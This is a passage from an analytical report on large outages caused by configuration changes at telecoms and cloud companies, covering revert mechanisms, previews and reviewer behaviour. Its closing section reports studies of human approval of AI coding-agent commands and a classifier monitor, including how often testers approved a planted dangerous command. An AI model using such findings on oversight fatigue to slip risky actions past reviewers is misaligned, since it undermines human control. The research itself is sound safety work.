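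Earlier success is good evidence of safety when engineers repeat the same change on similar machines. But the phases of an upgrade are different changes, so five successful ones are weak evidence that deleting a filter in the sixth is safe. Rogers has since replaced the algorithm with one that would have rated the deletion "High", although a higher rating helps only if reviewers act on it.

When the core failed, almost everything Rogers needed for the repair failed with it. The management network ran over the core, the network operations centre had no backup connection from another company, and most staff had phones on Rogers' own mobile network. At 6:00 a.m. the chief technology officer contacted his counterparts at two rival companies and warned them of a possible cyberattack. Staff arrived at the operations centre 2 hours and 7 minutes after the deletion. Rogers took nearly five hours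 to send other companies' SIM cards to its remote sites so that people there could talk to the crisis team.

Engineers needed about 14 hours to find the cause, and for part of that time they could not read the failed routers' error logs. They had also made several changes that night and could not tell which one to reverse. At first they concentrated on the core routers, which had crashed, although the flood was coming from the distribution routers. With the logs, they would probably have corrected this diagnosis sooner, so the delays overlap. Xona Partners said the engineers lost access to network equipment for "several hours", and most of the entries that would give a more precise figure are redacted in the published timeline.

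### Optus: routers that disconnected themselves

Optus, Australia's second-largest telephone company, had about 10.2 million subscribers when it suffered an outage on 8 November 2023. Its parent company, Singtel, set off the outage by upgrading software at an internet exchange from which Optus received routes. During the upgrade, the routes reached Optus through an alternative router with a different configuration, and far more routing information arrived than usual. At about 4:05 a.m., according to Parliament of Australia's *The Optus network outage*, the excess pushed almost 90 Optus routers past a preset safety limit, and they disconnected themselves from the core network.

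iTnews' *Optus outage blamed on edge router default settings* reports that the limits were default settings from Cisco, which made the routers. Optus's chief executive, Kelly Bayer Rosmarin, told a Senate committee that the company's network team had not known about the limits. In Parliament of Australia's *Optus' response to the network outage*, she says that Singtel's upgrade triggered the outage but the routers were the root cause.

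A preview of Singtel's upgrade would not have included settings inside Optus's routers, and Optus had no change of its own to preview. The outage therefore counts as visible only in operation. It is another borderline case, because Optus could in principle have simulated a switch to the alternative router, but the simulation would have shown the problem only if it had included a limit that the team didn't know existed.

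Rogers' core routers had no limit on how many routes they accepted and crashed, while Optus's routers had a limit and disconnected themselves from the network when they reached it. Customers lost service in both cases. Xona Partners recommends such limits to every operator, and they are probably still worth having, but an engineer also needs to know whether a router that reaches its limit will ignore the surplus routes or disconnect from the network.

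For about six hours, Optus's engineers pursued six theories, including a cyberattack and a fault in their own overnight work. Reversing that work did not help. At 10:21 a.m. they found that resetting the routing connections restored service, and the first home internet connections returned at 10:38. But in iTnews' *Optus had not contemplated an outage as big as November 8*, managing director of networks Lambo Kanagaratnam explained that staff had to visit 14 sites to restart equipment they could not restart remotely while the network was down. Optus declared the outage over at 4 p.m.

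At least 2,697 calls to the emergency number failed. One likely reason is that some 3G towers kept transmitting after losing their connection to the core network, so nearby phones stayed connected to them instead of looking for another company's network. Some Rogers customers had the same problem in 2022.

### How much time did the loss of access cost?

None of the four companies published how much time engineers lost to access problems alone. The closest available breakdown separates the time before engineers knew the cause, or at least a remedy that worked, from the time after.

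| Outage | Until engineers knew what to do | From then until service was largely normal | Main obstacle to access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, 2019 | 1 hour 16 minutes | 3 hours 9 minutes | Tools slowed by congestion |
| Facebook, 2021 | Not published | Not published | Both remote connections down, strict site security |
| Rogers, 2022 | About 14 hours | About 12 hours | Management network and staff phones down |
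| Optus, 2023 | 6 hours 16 minutes | 5 hours 39 minutes | Visits to 14 sites |

Lost access mostly delayed the diagnosis at Rogers. At Optus it clearly delayed the repair, but whether it also delayed the diagnosis is uncertain, since engineers had some equipment logs and alerts to work from. Lost access doesn't explain all of the repair time. Both companies restored traffic gradually, and would have done so even with perfect remote access, because millions of phones trying to reconnect at once can overload a mobile network.

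### Automatic revert

An automatic revert undoes a configuration change after a set time unless someone confirms it. The router reverses the change itself, so engineers who have lost access don't need to reach it.

An ordinary reversal isn't enough when a change cuts off the engineer who made it. On a mailing list for network engineers, DeLong (2022), in *junos config commit question*, suggested that an engineer who had made a mistake could load the previous configuration and apply it. Another engineer, Jay Hennigan, replied that this fails if the engineer is working remotely and the mistake has cut off the connection, because the engineer can no longer type the commands to undo it. DeLong answered that the engineer should have used the automatic revert.

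On routers made by Juniper Networks, the command is `commit confirmed`. A typical session looks like this:

```
user@router# show | compare
user@router# commit confirmed 5
commit confirmed will be automatically rolled back in 5 minutes unless confirmed
commit complete

user@router# commit
commit complete
```

It works as follows:

1. `show | compare` displays the diff between the proposed configuration and the active one.
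2. `commit confirmed 5` activates the new configuration and starts a five-minute countdown on the router.
3. The engineer uses the gap before the next command to test the change, ideally by opening a new connection to the router and checking that traffic still flows.
4. A plain `commit` makes the change permanent. If the router does not receive it in time, it restores the previous configuration.

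The countdown lasts 10 minutes unless the engineer specifies another time, according to Juniper Networks' *Activating a Junos Configuration but Requiring Confirmation* (2012). A 2022 Juniper Networks manual gives the permitted range as 1 to 65,535 minutes (about 45 days). The main annoyance is that the router also reverses a good change if the engineer forgets to confirm it. For this reason, one contributor to *junos config commit question* keeps an egg timer beside the keyboard that beeps after three minutes, leaving two minutes to check the connection and confirm.

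Software can confirm a change instead of an engineer. Junos Space, a management platform from Juniper Networks, applies a change with a countdown and then contacts the router to verify the new configuration. The platform confirms the change if the check succeeds; otherwise, the router goes back to the old configuration. This removes the risk that an engineer will forget to confirm, but it tests only whether the platform can reach the router and find the right settings there, so a router that is discarding customers' traffic could still pass.

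A countdown also protects only against harm that appears before it expires. The caches in OpenAI's outage hid the damage for about twice as long as Juniper's default countdown. A longer countdown would cover such delays but would also leave an unnoticed bad change active for longer.

Of the four outages, Rogers' is the easiest to use for assessing automatic revert. The core began to fail within two minutes of the 4:43 change. If the engineer had set the default ten-minute countdown and waited a few minutes before confirming, they would probably have lost the connection, and the distribution router would have restored the filter at 4:53 without anyone having to work out which of the night's changes was to blame. Confirming after one minute would have cancelled that protection, though, and the core routers might still have needed a restart by hand. Rogers had not configured automatic revert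 on either type of router, and Xona Partners considered it "unclear" whether it would have helped on the distribution routers. Rogers has since introduced it on the core routers, but that alone would not have reversed the faulty edit, which was on a distribution router.

Automatic rollback might have shortened Facebook's outage even more, since each backbone router could have restored its own links without waiting for engineers to get into the data centers. This assumes that the command changed the routers' configuration, and Facebook did not say whether it did.

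A countdown would have helped Google Cloud little. Software could have restarted the stopped jobs after 10 minutes, but their configuration was gone, and the network had kept working for only a few minutes without them. A countdown would not have helped Optus, because Optus had no faulty change to reverse.

### A separate management network

After its outage, Rogers built a management network with its own routers and physical links. At some sites it also bought connections from other telecoms companies and ran them to the routers' consoles, so that engineers can reach the consoles from home. A console is a port through which an engineer can control a router even when its normal network connections are down. Xona Partners considers such redundancy mandatory and recommends adding satellite links.

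Such a network would have saved Rogers many hours, because engineers could have read the error logs from the start. It would not have saved all 14 hours, because there was also confusion over which change was to blame. At Optus, staff could have restarted most of the routers without travelling, which would have sped up the repair, but engineers would still have had to work out which of six theories was right. The Australian Government (2024) has agreed that operators should be required to keep remote access to their management tools when the core network fails. By then, Optus had said it was already making that change.

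At Google Cloud, the repair tools were still connected to the equipment, but the links were congested. A separate network for the tools would have shortened the search for the cause. Reserving part of the existing links for them would have done the same and been cheaper. With either option, engineers would still have had to recreate the lost configuration.

Facebook's engineers were cut off even though they already had out-of-band access. A second network helps only if nothing it uses depends on the main one, including DNS and the service that checks engineers' passwords. Such dependencies are easy to add by accident, and they have no effect until the main network fails. The second network also gives attackers another way in, so an operator has to secure it without making it depend on the systems it is meant to repair.

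### Checking the way back before the change

An operator can look for these dependencies in advance by checking that the path for undoing a change does not depend on the thing being changed. The check resembles a preview, but it starts from the assumption that the change goes badly. One way to do it is as follows:

1. Write down how to undo the change, and list everything the procedure needs: a connection to the machine, a login, DNS, a saved copy of the old configuration, and a way for staff to talk to each other.
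2. List everything the change could disable if it went as badly as possible. For a command sent to every backbone router, that means the whole backbone.
3. Remove those items from a model of the network and see whether each part of the undo procedure still works. A simulator such as Batfish can do this for the network connections, but someone has to trace logins, phones and door locks by hand.
4. If something fails, arrange a substitute before starting. This might be an automatic revert, or an engineer waiting on site with another company's SIM card.
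5. Log in through the backup connection and run a harmless command, to make sure that it works today.

At Rogers, the third step would have failed for the management network, the operations centre and the staff phones. Even without building a second network, the company could have stationed staff at the operations centre overnight and saved the two hours they took to get there. But the check would have had to cover changes rated "Low" as well, or Rogers would have skipped it, as it skipped the laboratory test.

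At Facebook, the check would have exposed the weakness of the out-of-band access if someone had run it, but few people would think to plan how to undo a command that only measures capacity. The second step therefore has to cover what a command could do, whatever its purpose. The same applies to automated maintenance such as Google's, where the software would have to run the check itself before stopping any jobs. The check could have shown that no copy of the control plane's configuration would survive, which caused most of Google's delay.

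A check tied to Optus's own changes would never have run, because the trigger came from another company, so Optus needed regular drills. It had held a drill simulating the loss of Western Australia and an attack on an exchange in South Australia, but Reuters' *Australian telco Optus tells lawmakers it had no plan* (2023) reports that the company never expected a nationwide failure because its network had alternative connections built in. Rogers had also held drills, but they missed the lack of spare phones and the operations centre's single connection. A drill would have found these problems only if it had cut off the whole core network, including the parts used by the people running the drill.

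## How many of the harmful changes looked benign?

In fifteen of the twenty outages, even an expert could not have seen the harm in the text of the change. A plan, a simulation or a trial run could have exposed it in nine of those fifteen cases, and in the other six it became visible only in operation. In the remaining five outages, the changed lines were enough to reveal the problem.

### The twenty outages

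An outage qualified for the sample if it was large, began with a deliberate change, and had a published account. The previous sections describe nineteen such outages. The twentieth is AT&T Mobility's nationwide outage of February 2024, which began when staff connected a piece of network equipment whose settings broke the company's design rules.

This count excludes the race condition in Amazon's DynamoDB because nobody had made a change. It also excludes Cloudflare's route leak of January 2026, which was too small, and the Azure Front Door outage of 9 October 2025, which was so closely related to the larger one 20 days later that including both would count much the same failure twice.

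Two of the twenty outages fit the rule loosely. Optus's parent company made the change that set off Optus's outage, and Microsoft 365 failed after several ordinary events coincided.

| Outage | What an approver would have seen | Harm visible in | Diff published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Seoul, November 2018 | One setting deleted, the minimum number of healthy servers | Text | No |
| Cloudflare, July 2020 | A list of addresses switched off inside a routing policy | Text | Yes |
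| Cloudflare, June 2022 | New labels on routes, and ten terms marked as reordered | Text | Yes |
| Rogers, July 2022 | A routing filter deleted during a clean-up | Text | No |
| AT&T Mobility, February 2024 | Settings for a new piece of network equipment | Text | No |
| Google Cloud, June 2019 | A maintenance event at one location | Computed effects | No |
| Google sign-in, December 2020 | A service registered with a new quota system | Computed effects | No |
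| Facebook, October 2021 | A command to measure spare capacity | Computed effects | No |
| UniSuper, May 2024 | A set-up form with one blank field | Computed effects | No |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | A new pattern for spotting suspicious behaviour | Computed effects | No |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | A quota policy with some blank fields | Computed effects | No |
| Cloudflare, July 2025 | A test location added to an unused service | Computed effects | No |
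| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | An internal testing tool switched off | Computed effects | No |
| Cloudflare, February 2026 | A task to remove prefixes at customers' request | Computed effects | In part |
| Fastly, June 2021 | One customer's valid edit to its own settings | Operation only | No |
| Optus, November 2023 | Nothing, since the change was at another company | Operation only | No |
| OpenAI, December 2024 | A new measuring program for every cluster | Operation only | No |
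| Azure Front Door, October 2025 | Customers' valid edits, one at a time | Operation only | No |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | More explicit database permissions | Operation only | No |
| Microsoft 365, 12 November 2026 | Planned maintenance and a shift of traffic | Operation only | No |

The last column is a serious weakness of the tally because seventeen of the grades rest on descriptions written after the cause was known. For the other three, Cloudflare published two full diffs and the faulty request from a third change. A description can make a fault look much easier to spot than it was. For example, "two terms moved below one that rejects everything" sounds like an obvious mistake, but the actual June 2022 diff was much harder to read.

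### The size of the uncertainty

Fifteen out of twenty is 75%, but twenty is a small number. A Wilson interval gives the range of true shares that would be reasonably compatible with a count like this if the outages were a random sample. For an observed share $\hat{p}$ in a sample of $n$, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

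where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With $\hat{p} = 0.75$ and $n = 20$, the interval runs from 53% to 89%. The share of outages that some kind of preview could have exposed is 14 out of 20, or 70%, with an interval from 48% to 85%.

Both intervals are too narrow because the outages are not independent. Six happened at Cloudflare, which publishes unusually detailed postmortems, and four at Google, counting UniSuper's. Outages at the same company involve the same tools and habits, and their postmortems are written in the same style. Even with either company excluded, most changes looked benign in the text: 11 of 14 (79%) without Cloudflare and 11 of 16 (69%) without Google.

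### Regrading the borderline cases

Several grades could reasonably have gone the other way. Three of the five outages in the "text" group might belong under computed effects:

- In Cloudflare's outage of June 2022, several engineers reviewed the diff and approved it.
- In Seoul, the diff showed a deleted line but not the very low default that replaced it.
- AT&T's faulty settings are unpublished, so the grade assumes that a reviewer could have compared them with the design rules.

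Moving all three would raise the count of benign-looking changes to 18.

Four outages could be regraded in the opposite direction. Cloudflare's outage of July 2025 would count as visible in the text if the grade applied to the June edit that contained the error. A rule against blank fields might have caught Google's quota policy and UniSuper's missing term, much as a rule could have caught Seoul's missing setting. Facebook never published its command, and an expert might have seen at once that the command would disconnect the backbone. Regrading all four would lower the count to 11.

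The plausible range is therefore 11 to 18 of the 20 changes, or 55% to 90%. More than half looked benign even under the least favourable grading, though the Wilson interval for 11 out of 20 extends down to 34%.

The boundary between computed effects and operation is about as uncertain. The outages at CrowdStrike, at Google in June 2025 and at Cloudflare on 5 December 2025 count as visible in computed effects only if running the real program with the new setting counts as a preview. If it doesn't, previews could have exposed 11 of the 20. The total rises to 17 if it does and if operators could also have rehearsed Cloudflare's whole chain of programs, estimated OpenAI's load from its small test cluster and simulated Optus's switch to another router.

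### Why the figure is not a rate for all changes

It would be wrong to conclude that 75% of harmful changes look benign. Outages come from the harmful changes that got past reviewers, and reviewers are much better at stopping the ones that look harmful. A made-up example shows how large this effect can be:

1. Engineers propose 1,000 harmful changes. In 800 of them the harm is visible in the text, and in 200 it is not.
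2. Reviewers stop 95% of the first group, so 40 changes get through.
3. They stop only 10% of the second group, so 180 get through.
4. Of the 220 changes that cause trouble, 180 looked benign. That is 82%, although only 20% of the harmful proposals looked benign.

Better reviewing would raise the 82% further, because reviewers would catch more of the visible faults before they caused outages. A high share of outages from benign-looking changes is therefore compatible with excellent reviewing.

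By this tally, reading the changed lines perfectly would have prevented at most five of these twenty outages, or nine under the regrading that counts the fewest changes as benign. To prevent the rest, operators would have needed a different kind of preview or a protection that works after the change is applied.

Changes that reviewers or tools catch rarely leave a public record. One exception is Alibaba's short list of risky changes that its network simulator caught in 2024. The list includes wrong commands and flawed designs, but Alibaba does not say how many of them a careful reader could have spotted.

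Choosing large outages also biases the sample. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, written after one of Cloudflare's outages, notes a pattern of global configuration errors causing large outages. A bad setting that affects one office seldom gets a public postmortem, so the sample provides little evidence about small changes.

Severe failures may also be more likely to have hidden causes. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage*, examined configuration problems that customers had reported to a large American storage company. In some cases the faulty setting controlled something the program did not need at startup, such as switching to a backup machine. An administrator could restart the program and see it working without knowing that the switch to the backup would fail. Such errors made up 47.6% of all cases but 75% of the most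 severe ones. If other systems behave similarly, a sample of famous disasters will contain a larger share of hidden errors than a sample of ordinary faults.

Hindsight can make a harmful change look more dangerous than it did at the time. Once a reader knows that Rogers's deleted filter was holding back the full internet routing table, deleting it looks reckless. The people who approved the deletion saw one more edit in the sixth phase of an upgrade that had gone well so far. Even where an expert could have seen the harm, a typical reviewer on an ordinary night would have been much less likely to notice it. Probably all twenty changes looked benign enough to the people in charge to go ahead.

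Operators also have some reason to describe a faulty change as routine, because that makes the failure look like bad luck. Too few diffs are public to measure how much this affects the grades.

### Facebook's three types of error

Studies inside companies avoid one of these problems, because they also include incidents that the public never heard about. The most relevant one is now more than a decade old. Tang and colleagues (2015), in *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook*, described a system in which thousands of engineers changed the site's configuration thousands of times a day. They also classified the configuration errors behind high-impact incidents over three months:

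| Type of error | Share |
|---|---|
| Obvious errors, such as typos | 42% |
| Subtle errors, such as unexpected effects on load | 36% |
| Valid changes that exposed bugs in program code | 22% |

Xu, Jin and colleagues quote the first figure. *Configuration Testing* (Xu and Legunsen, 2019) gives the third, and the second is the remainder. *Automated Reasoning and Detection of Specious Configuration in Large Systems* (Hu, Huang and Huang, 2020) also reports that more than half of the errors were subtle settings that counted as valid.

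If "obvious" roughly corresponds to "visible in the text", 58% of Facebook's harmful changes looked benign, compared with 75% in the tally. The tally's Wilson interval includes 58%, so the two results are compatible. However, the categories match only loosely, because Facebook sorted errors by their nature, not by what a preview would have shown. For example, a subtle load error might be easy to find in a simulation.

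The 42% is surprisingly high given how many checks these changes had to pass. Facebook's tools tested each configuration against rules that engineers had written, and another engineer reviewed it as they would program code. Changes affecting the main products also went through automatic tests in an isolated copy of the site. Finally, a canary test applied the change to only some of the servers, for instance 20 at first and then a cluster of thousands, and compared measures such as how often people clicked on links.

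Later papers give a different impression. Sun and colleagues write that harmful changes are rarely trivial mistakes such as typos, because companies review and validate changes before releasing them. They base this on their experience of analysing hundreds of incidents and give no count. Facebook's figures deserve more weight because they come from a count, although it covers only three months at one company. Practice may also have improved in the five years between the two papers. Xu and Legunsen, drawing on earlier studies, report that 46.3% to 61.9% of harmful misconfigurations had legal values, which means that 38.1% to 53.7% had illegal ones.

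The 22% for valid changes that exposed bugs is lower than the 35% in the tally, where seven of the twenty outages involved a latent defect in the software that used the new setting or carried the extra load. With samples this small, the gap could easily be due to chance. It could also arise because the tally covers famous outages, and a bug present on every machine can bring all the machines down together.

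### What a subtle error looks like

Hu and colleagues describe a change that would have looked harmless to almost anyone who read the diff. A program had always traced requests, until an engineer made the tracing adjustable with a setting that started at 0.0. To restore the old behaviour, the engineer changed the setting to 1.0, believing that this would trace all requests from internal users. Because of a subtlety in the code, it traced every request from every user, which overloaded the web servers and the databases behind them and caused a major outage.

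The change had also gone through a canary on a small test cluster. Engineers saw a slight increase in the traffic that tracing sent to a database and considered it too small to matter. The increase was a warning, but it was small because the test was small, much as happened at OpenAI four years later.

Other subtle settings do harm only under certain workloads. The database MySQL has a setting called `autocommit`, which makes it save each change permanently as soon as the change is complete. Hu and colleagues found that turning the setting on made little difference to MySQL's speed in a mixed workload of mostly reading, but made the database six times slower when the work was mainly adding new records. A one-word diff would be identical in both cases, and a test would find the problem only if it used the second workload.

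They built a tool, Violet, to find such cases by analysing program code. Violet treats a setting as an unknown value and, wherever the program's behaviour depends on that value, follows both branches, records the conditions that lead to each, and compares their performance. For `autocommit`, it could report that the slow branch runs only when the setting is on and somebody is writing data. Violet detected 15 of 17 known cases in four widely used programs, along with nine that nobody had reported, seven of which developers confirmed.

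As tools improve, they could therefore compute in advance the effects of some changes that today are visible only in operation. But Violet needs the program's source code, and it looks for slow paths on a single system. It would not have predicted how thousands of OpenAI's machines would together overload a control plane.

### How often configuration changes cause outages

The host of Meta's podcast episode on configuration says that when a major site goes down, there is a good chance the root cause given in the postmortem will be a configuration change. Published figures for the share of outages caused by configuration changes range from about a tenth to about a half, mainly because researchers count different things.

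Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* draws on the largest set of internal records, a sample of thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017. Releases of new code triggered 37% of the outages, and releases of new configuration triggered 31%. The next most common trigger, a change in users' behaviour, accounted for 9%, and hardware accounted for 2%.

Google also lists the underlying causes. Software faults come first at 41%, followed by failures in the development process at 20% and complex system behaviour at 17%. Configuration is not among the top five, the smallest of which is network failure at 2.75%, so Google either had no separate category for it or attributed no more than 2.75% of outages to it. The same outage can therefore count as a configuration failure in a table of triggers and a software failure in a table of causes, as several of the twenty would. Google does not publish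 a breakdown that combines triggers and causes, so its figures cannot show how many of the configuration releases contained a visible mistake.

Facebook's share was lower, with configuration changes causing 16% of its service-level incidents, according to Sun and colleagues. MaisonBisson's *Common root causes of intra data center network incidents at Facebook* reproduces a table in which misconfiguration accounts for 13% of network incidents inside Facebook's data centres between 2011 and 2018, maintenance for 17% and bugs for 12%. Some of the maintenance presumably also involved configuration changes.

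Public reports give the weakest evidence. *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016) used news reports and postmortems to study 597 outages at 32 popular internet services between 2009 and 2015. No report gave a cause for 355 of them. Configuration was a cause in 34 of the remaining 242, or 14%. The paper gives 10% because it divides by the total number of causes, and an outage can have several.

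Such percentages are easily quoted with the wrong denominator. *A Large Scale Study of Data Center Network Reliability*, the Facebook study behind the network figures, cites Gunawi and colleagues as showing that network incidents contributed to 15% of the 597 outages. But the 15% is a share of the known causes, and network problems appear in 52 outages, which is 9% of the total.

Of the 34 configuration outages, 13 (38%) also involved a software bug, close to the 35% in the tally, and 12 also involved excessive load. The true share involving bugs may be higher, since the researchers recorded a bug only if a report explicitly mentioned one. In one case, servers received a correct new setting, but all the client machines treated it as invalid and flooded the system with queries.

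*Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports the newest broad figures, from the Uptime Institute, which surveys data centre operators. Organisations that had suffered major network outages in the past three years were asked to name up to three of the most common causes. Configuration or change management failures were named most often, by 41%. For outages of IT systems and software, 51% named configuration or change management, just behind software or firmware faults at 53%.

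These are shares of respondents, so they can't be compared directly with Google's 31% of outages. The samples are also small. Only 74 respondents answered the question about IT systems, so the gap between 51% and 53% is one or two people. The network figure fell by nine percentage points in a year, but with 122 respondents, that could be chance. Uptime rates public reports as a "Poor" source for tracking outages and its own surveys as fair to good.

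For AI services, the best internal evidence is from Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models for its customers. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents there from June 2020 to February 2024. Bugs in program code caused 21.5% of the severe incidents analysed in depth, but only 7.6% of the fixes were code changes, because engineers preferred faster remedies such as returning to an earlier version.

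Microsoft's data also suggest that problems may be harder to detect in running AI services than in other running cloud services. People, such as customers or engineers, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services. Automatic monitors found the rest. One reason is that a model can respond promptly and still give bad answers, which ordinary health checks don't measure. A configuration change that made the answers worse could therefore pass both a preview and a canary. The gap may have narrowed since, because almost half of the generative AI services were still at the development or preview stage at the time.

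None of these studies shows that configuration changes are especially dangerous. Surfing Complexity's *Why do config changes keep coming up in major incidents?* (2021) suggests that their prominence might be an illusion, either because people remember the outages that fit the pattern or because configuration changes are so common. Xu and Legunsen note that engineers at Facebook changed configuration more often than code. If the same was true at Google, a single configuration release was less likely to cause an outage than a single code release, since configuration triggered fewer outages in total. Google doesn't publish the number of releases, so the risk per change is unknown.

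## Do people stop a harmful change when the preview shows it?

A preview can prevent an outage only if somebody reads it and acts on it. In five of the twenty outages, the changed lines alone were enough to show the harm, but all five changes went ahead. Several engineers had reviewed one of them, Cloudflare's reordered routing policy of June 2022. At AT&T Mobility, nobody did the required review.

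### AT&T Mobility, February 2024

In the early hours of 22 February 2024, an employee of AT&T Mobility, which runs a nationwide US mobile network, connected a new piece of equipment to add capacity during routine maintenance. Its settings did not follow the company's design rules, and other equipment passed the resulting error deeper into the network. Three minutes after the employee connected the equipment, an automatic safeguard called protect mode had disconnected every device to stop the fault from spreading.

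According to the *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024) by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, the outage affected more than 125 million devices and blocked more than 92 million voice calls and more than 25,000 calls to emergency call centres. Engineers removed the faulty equipment in just under two hours, but full service took at least 12 hours to return because all the phones tried to register again at the same time.

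One employee configured the equipment wrongly, and another loaded the change into the live network. AT&T's procedures required a peer review, but nobody did one, and the company had no effective way to keep unreviewed changes out of the network. Laboratory tests had also missed the problem. The FCC does not establish how much testing AT&T did after the installation, but the outage began so quickly that better testing at that stage could have shortened it but not prevented it.

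The FCC also found that proper controls on the neighbouring equipment would have prevented the outage, whatever the new equipment did. Within 48 hours AT&T had searched its network for equipment without those controls and added them. It later introduced procedures to prevent maintenance from starting until the required reviews are confirmed complete. The added controls work even if a reviewer misses the mistake, which could still happen under the new procedures.

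### Does "procedure not followed" explain an outage?

The FCC puts much of the blame on AT&T's failure to follow procedure. In a notice to the industry, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers* (2024), the FCC argues that known best practices would probably have prevented the outage or made it less severe. These include checking complex configuration changes before applying them, testing new procedures in a laboratory that simulates the real network and its load, and having a written plan for undoing the change. All of these practices had existed for almost a decade or more. The FCC adds that a lack of checks such as peer or management reviews had also contributed to other recent outages.

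Software engineer Lorin Hochstein objects to this kind of explanation in *Verizon outage report predictions* (2026), a post on Hochstein's blog, Surfing Complexity. The post appeared the day after a major outage at Verizon, before the company had released any details. Hochstein predicted that the eventual report would blame engineers for not following the documented procedure, as reports on outages at AT&T and Optus had. Hochstein thinks investigators who stop there learn nothing about why the engineers' decisions made sense to them at the time.

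Hochstein's main example is a later Optus outage, on 18 September 2025. About 75% of emergency calls from several Australian states and territories failed for almost 14 hours. Engineers from Nokia, a contractor, were upgrading 18 firewalls for Optus. After 15 successful upgrades, they took the sixteenth firewall out of service without first sending its traffic elsewhere. The network automatically rerouted ordinary calls but not emergency calls.

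Hochstein points out that the engineer had correctly carried out the procedure Nokia had chosen, although an independent review for Optus listed ten mistakes and blamed "a lack of disciplined adherence to procedure". Three Nokia engineers had reviewed the procedure without noticing that it lacked a rerouting step. Taking the firewall out of service was meant as a precaution, because the engineer had doubts about the procedure.

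Hochstein goes slightly too far in claiming that none of the ten mistakes involved a failure to follow the process. The first mistake was that some engineers did not attend the meetings where they were supposed to assess the effects of the work. The three reviewers are still the more important part of the case. A missing step, like the blank field in UniSuper's set-up form, is hard to spot because a reviewer has to know what should have been there.

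Engineers at both companies also received alerts during the upgrade. Nokia's engineers assumed theirs was a false alarm caused by the work. Optus's engineers asked Nokia whether their alert was related to the upgrade, and nobody investigated further. People can see a warning and still explain it away, especially if they expect the work to cause alerts.

The objection applies less well to AT&T. The FCC does not say why nobody reviewed the change, or whether the second employee believed somebody had. If AT&T's engineers often skipped reviews without trouble, a reminder to follow the rules would achieve little. However, the FCC also criticised the lack of technical controls, and AT&T's remedies depend less on individual discipline than a reminder would.

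The FCC says that an adequate review should have stopped AT&T's change, but it has not published the settings, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious the mistake was. Following procedure is also not enough if the procedure is weak. Rogers' risk algorithm, for instance, had lowered the rating of the company's disastrous change to "Low". The FCC is probably right that AT&T's review would have been worth having, but the example of Nokia's three reviewers is a reason not to assume it would have worked.

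### An engineer who ignored a failed canary

A canary test at Facebook rejected a configuration change, but the engineer ignored the rejection and went ahead, according to the summary in Continuous Delivery 2.0's *Facebook Configuration Management (Six)*. The change caused crashes through a subtle race condition, a bug that depends on the order in which things happen.

Race conditions often appear intermittently, so the failed test might have looked like a fluke. Impatience is another possible reason. According to *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook*, the canary process took about 10 minutes, while saving an approved change and sending it to hundreds of thousands of servers took about 15 seconds.

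In another Facebook case, a canary test detected that a change was producing too many log messages and halted the rollout. Halting a rollout automatically is safer than leaving the decision to an engineer who wants to finish the job. It also works when no engineer is watching, and automation submitted 39% of Facebook's configuration changes at the time. Meta's later system blocks a change if any of its canaries detects a regression, as @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale* explains, but it protects only enrolled services.

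### How often do people approve an AI agent's requests?

A person supervising an AI agent may have to answer dozens or hundreds of approval requests a day, whereas an engineer at Facebook might have seen a failed canary only occasionally. The best data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which in its manual mode asks for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%.

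A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97 of every 100 commands are safe and useful, a perfect reviewer would approve 97 of them. The rise from 93% could mean the agent's requests had improved.

Users' settings are stronger evidence that they want to make fewer decisions. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved certain shell commands in advance. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed any shell command and another 43% whose rules were almost as broad, such as permission to run any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts, so a dangerous command would run without anyone seeing a request.

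### An experiment with a dangerous command

Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and told them only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even when approved.

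The testers blocked the command only 13.6% of the time. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier (a second AI model that judges each action) replaces most permission prompts. It blocked 89% of them. Anthropic published enough figures to reconstruct the overlap:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
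| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the classifier had both checked every command, and either could have blocked it, they would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught just 5% of the commands that the classifier missed.

The testers also did worse as a session went on, blocking about 17% of the clearly dangerous commands early but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That later rate is barely higher than the 3% of all prompts that ordinary users reject.

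Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but people who reach 50 prompts may also be the ones who click fastest. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily, may also contribute. The experiment cannot separate this bias from inattention because no testers reviewed the same commands from a human colleague.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default. The testers may also have performed worse than they would in real work, because a paid tester in an artificial environment has less reason to read carefully than someone whose own customers' data is at risk.

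In another respect, the test was easier than reviewing real infrastructure changes, because the danger was clear from the command's text. People guarding live systems might catch well over 13.6% of obvious dangers, but probably a smaller share of changes like the one at Fastly, where the danger wasn't apparent from the text.

Even a much better reviewer would let many dangerous commands through. Suppose an agent asks to run 200 commands in a day and one is clearly dangerous. At the testers' average rate, a reviewer would approve that command about six times out of seven. A reviewer who caught dangerous commands three times as often would still approve it more than half the time.

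### Longer plans and longer queues

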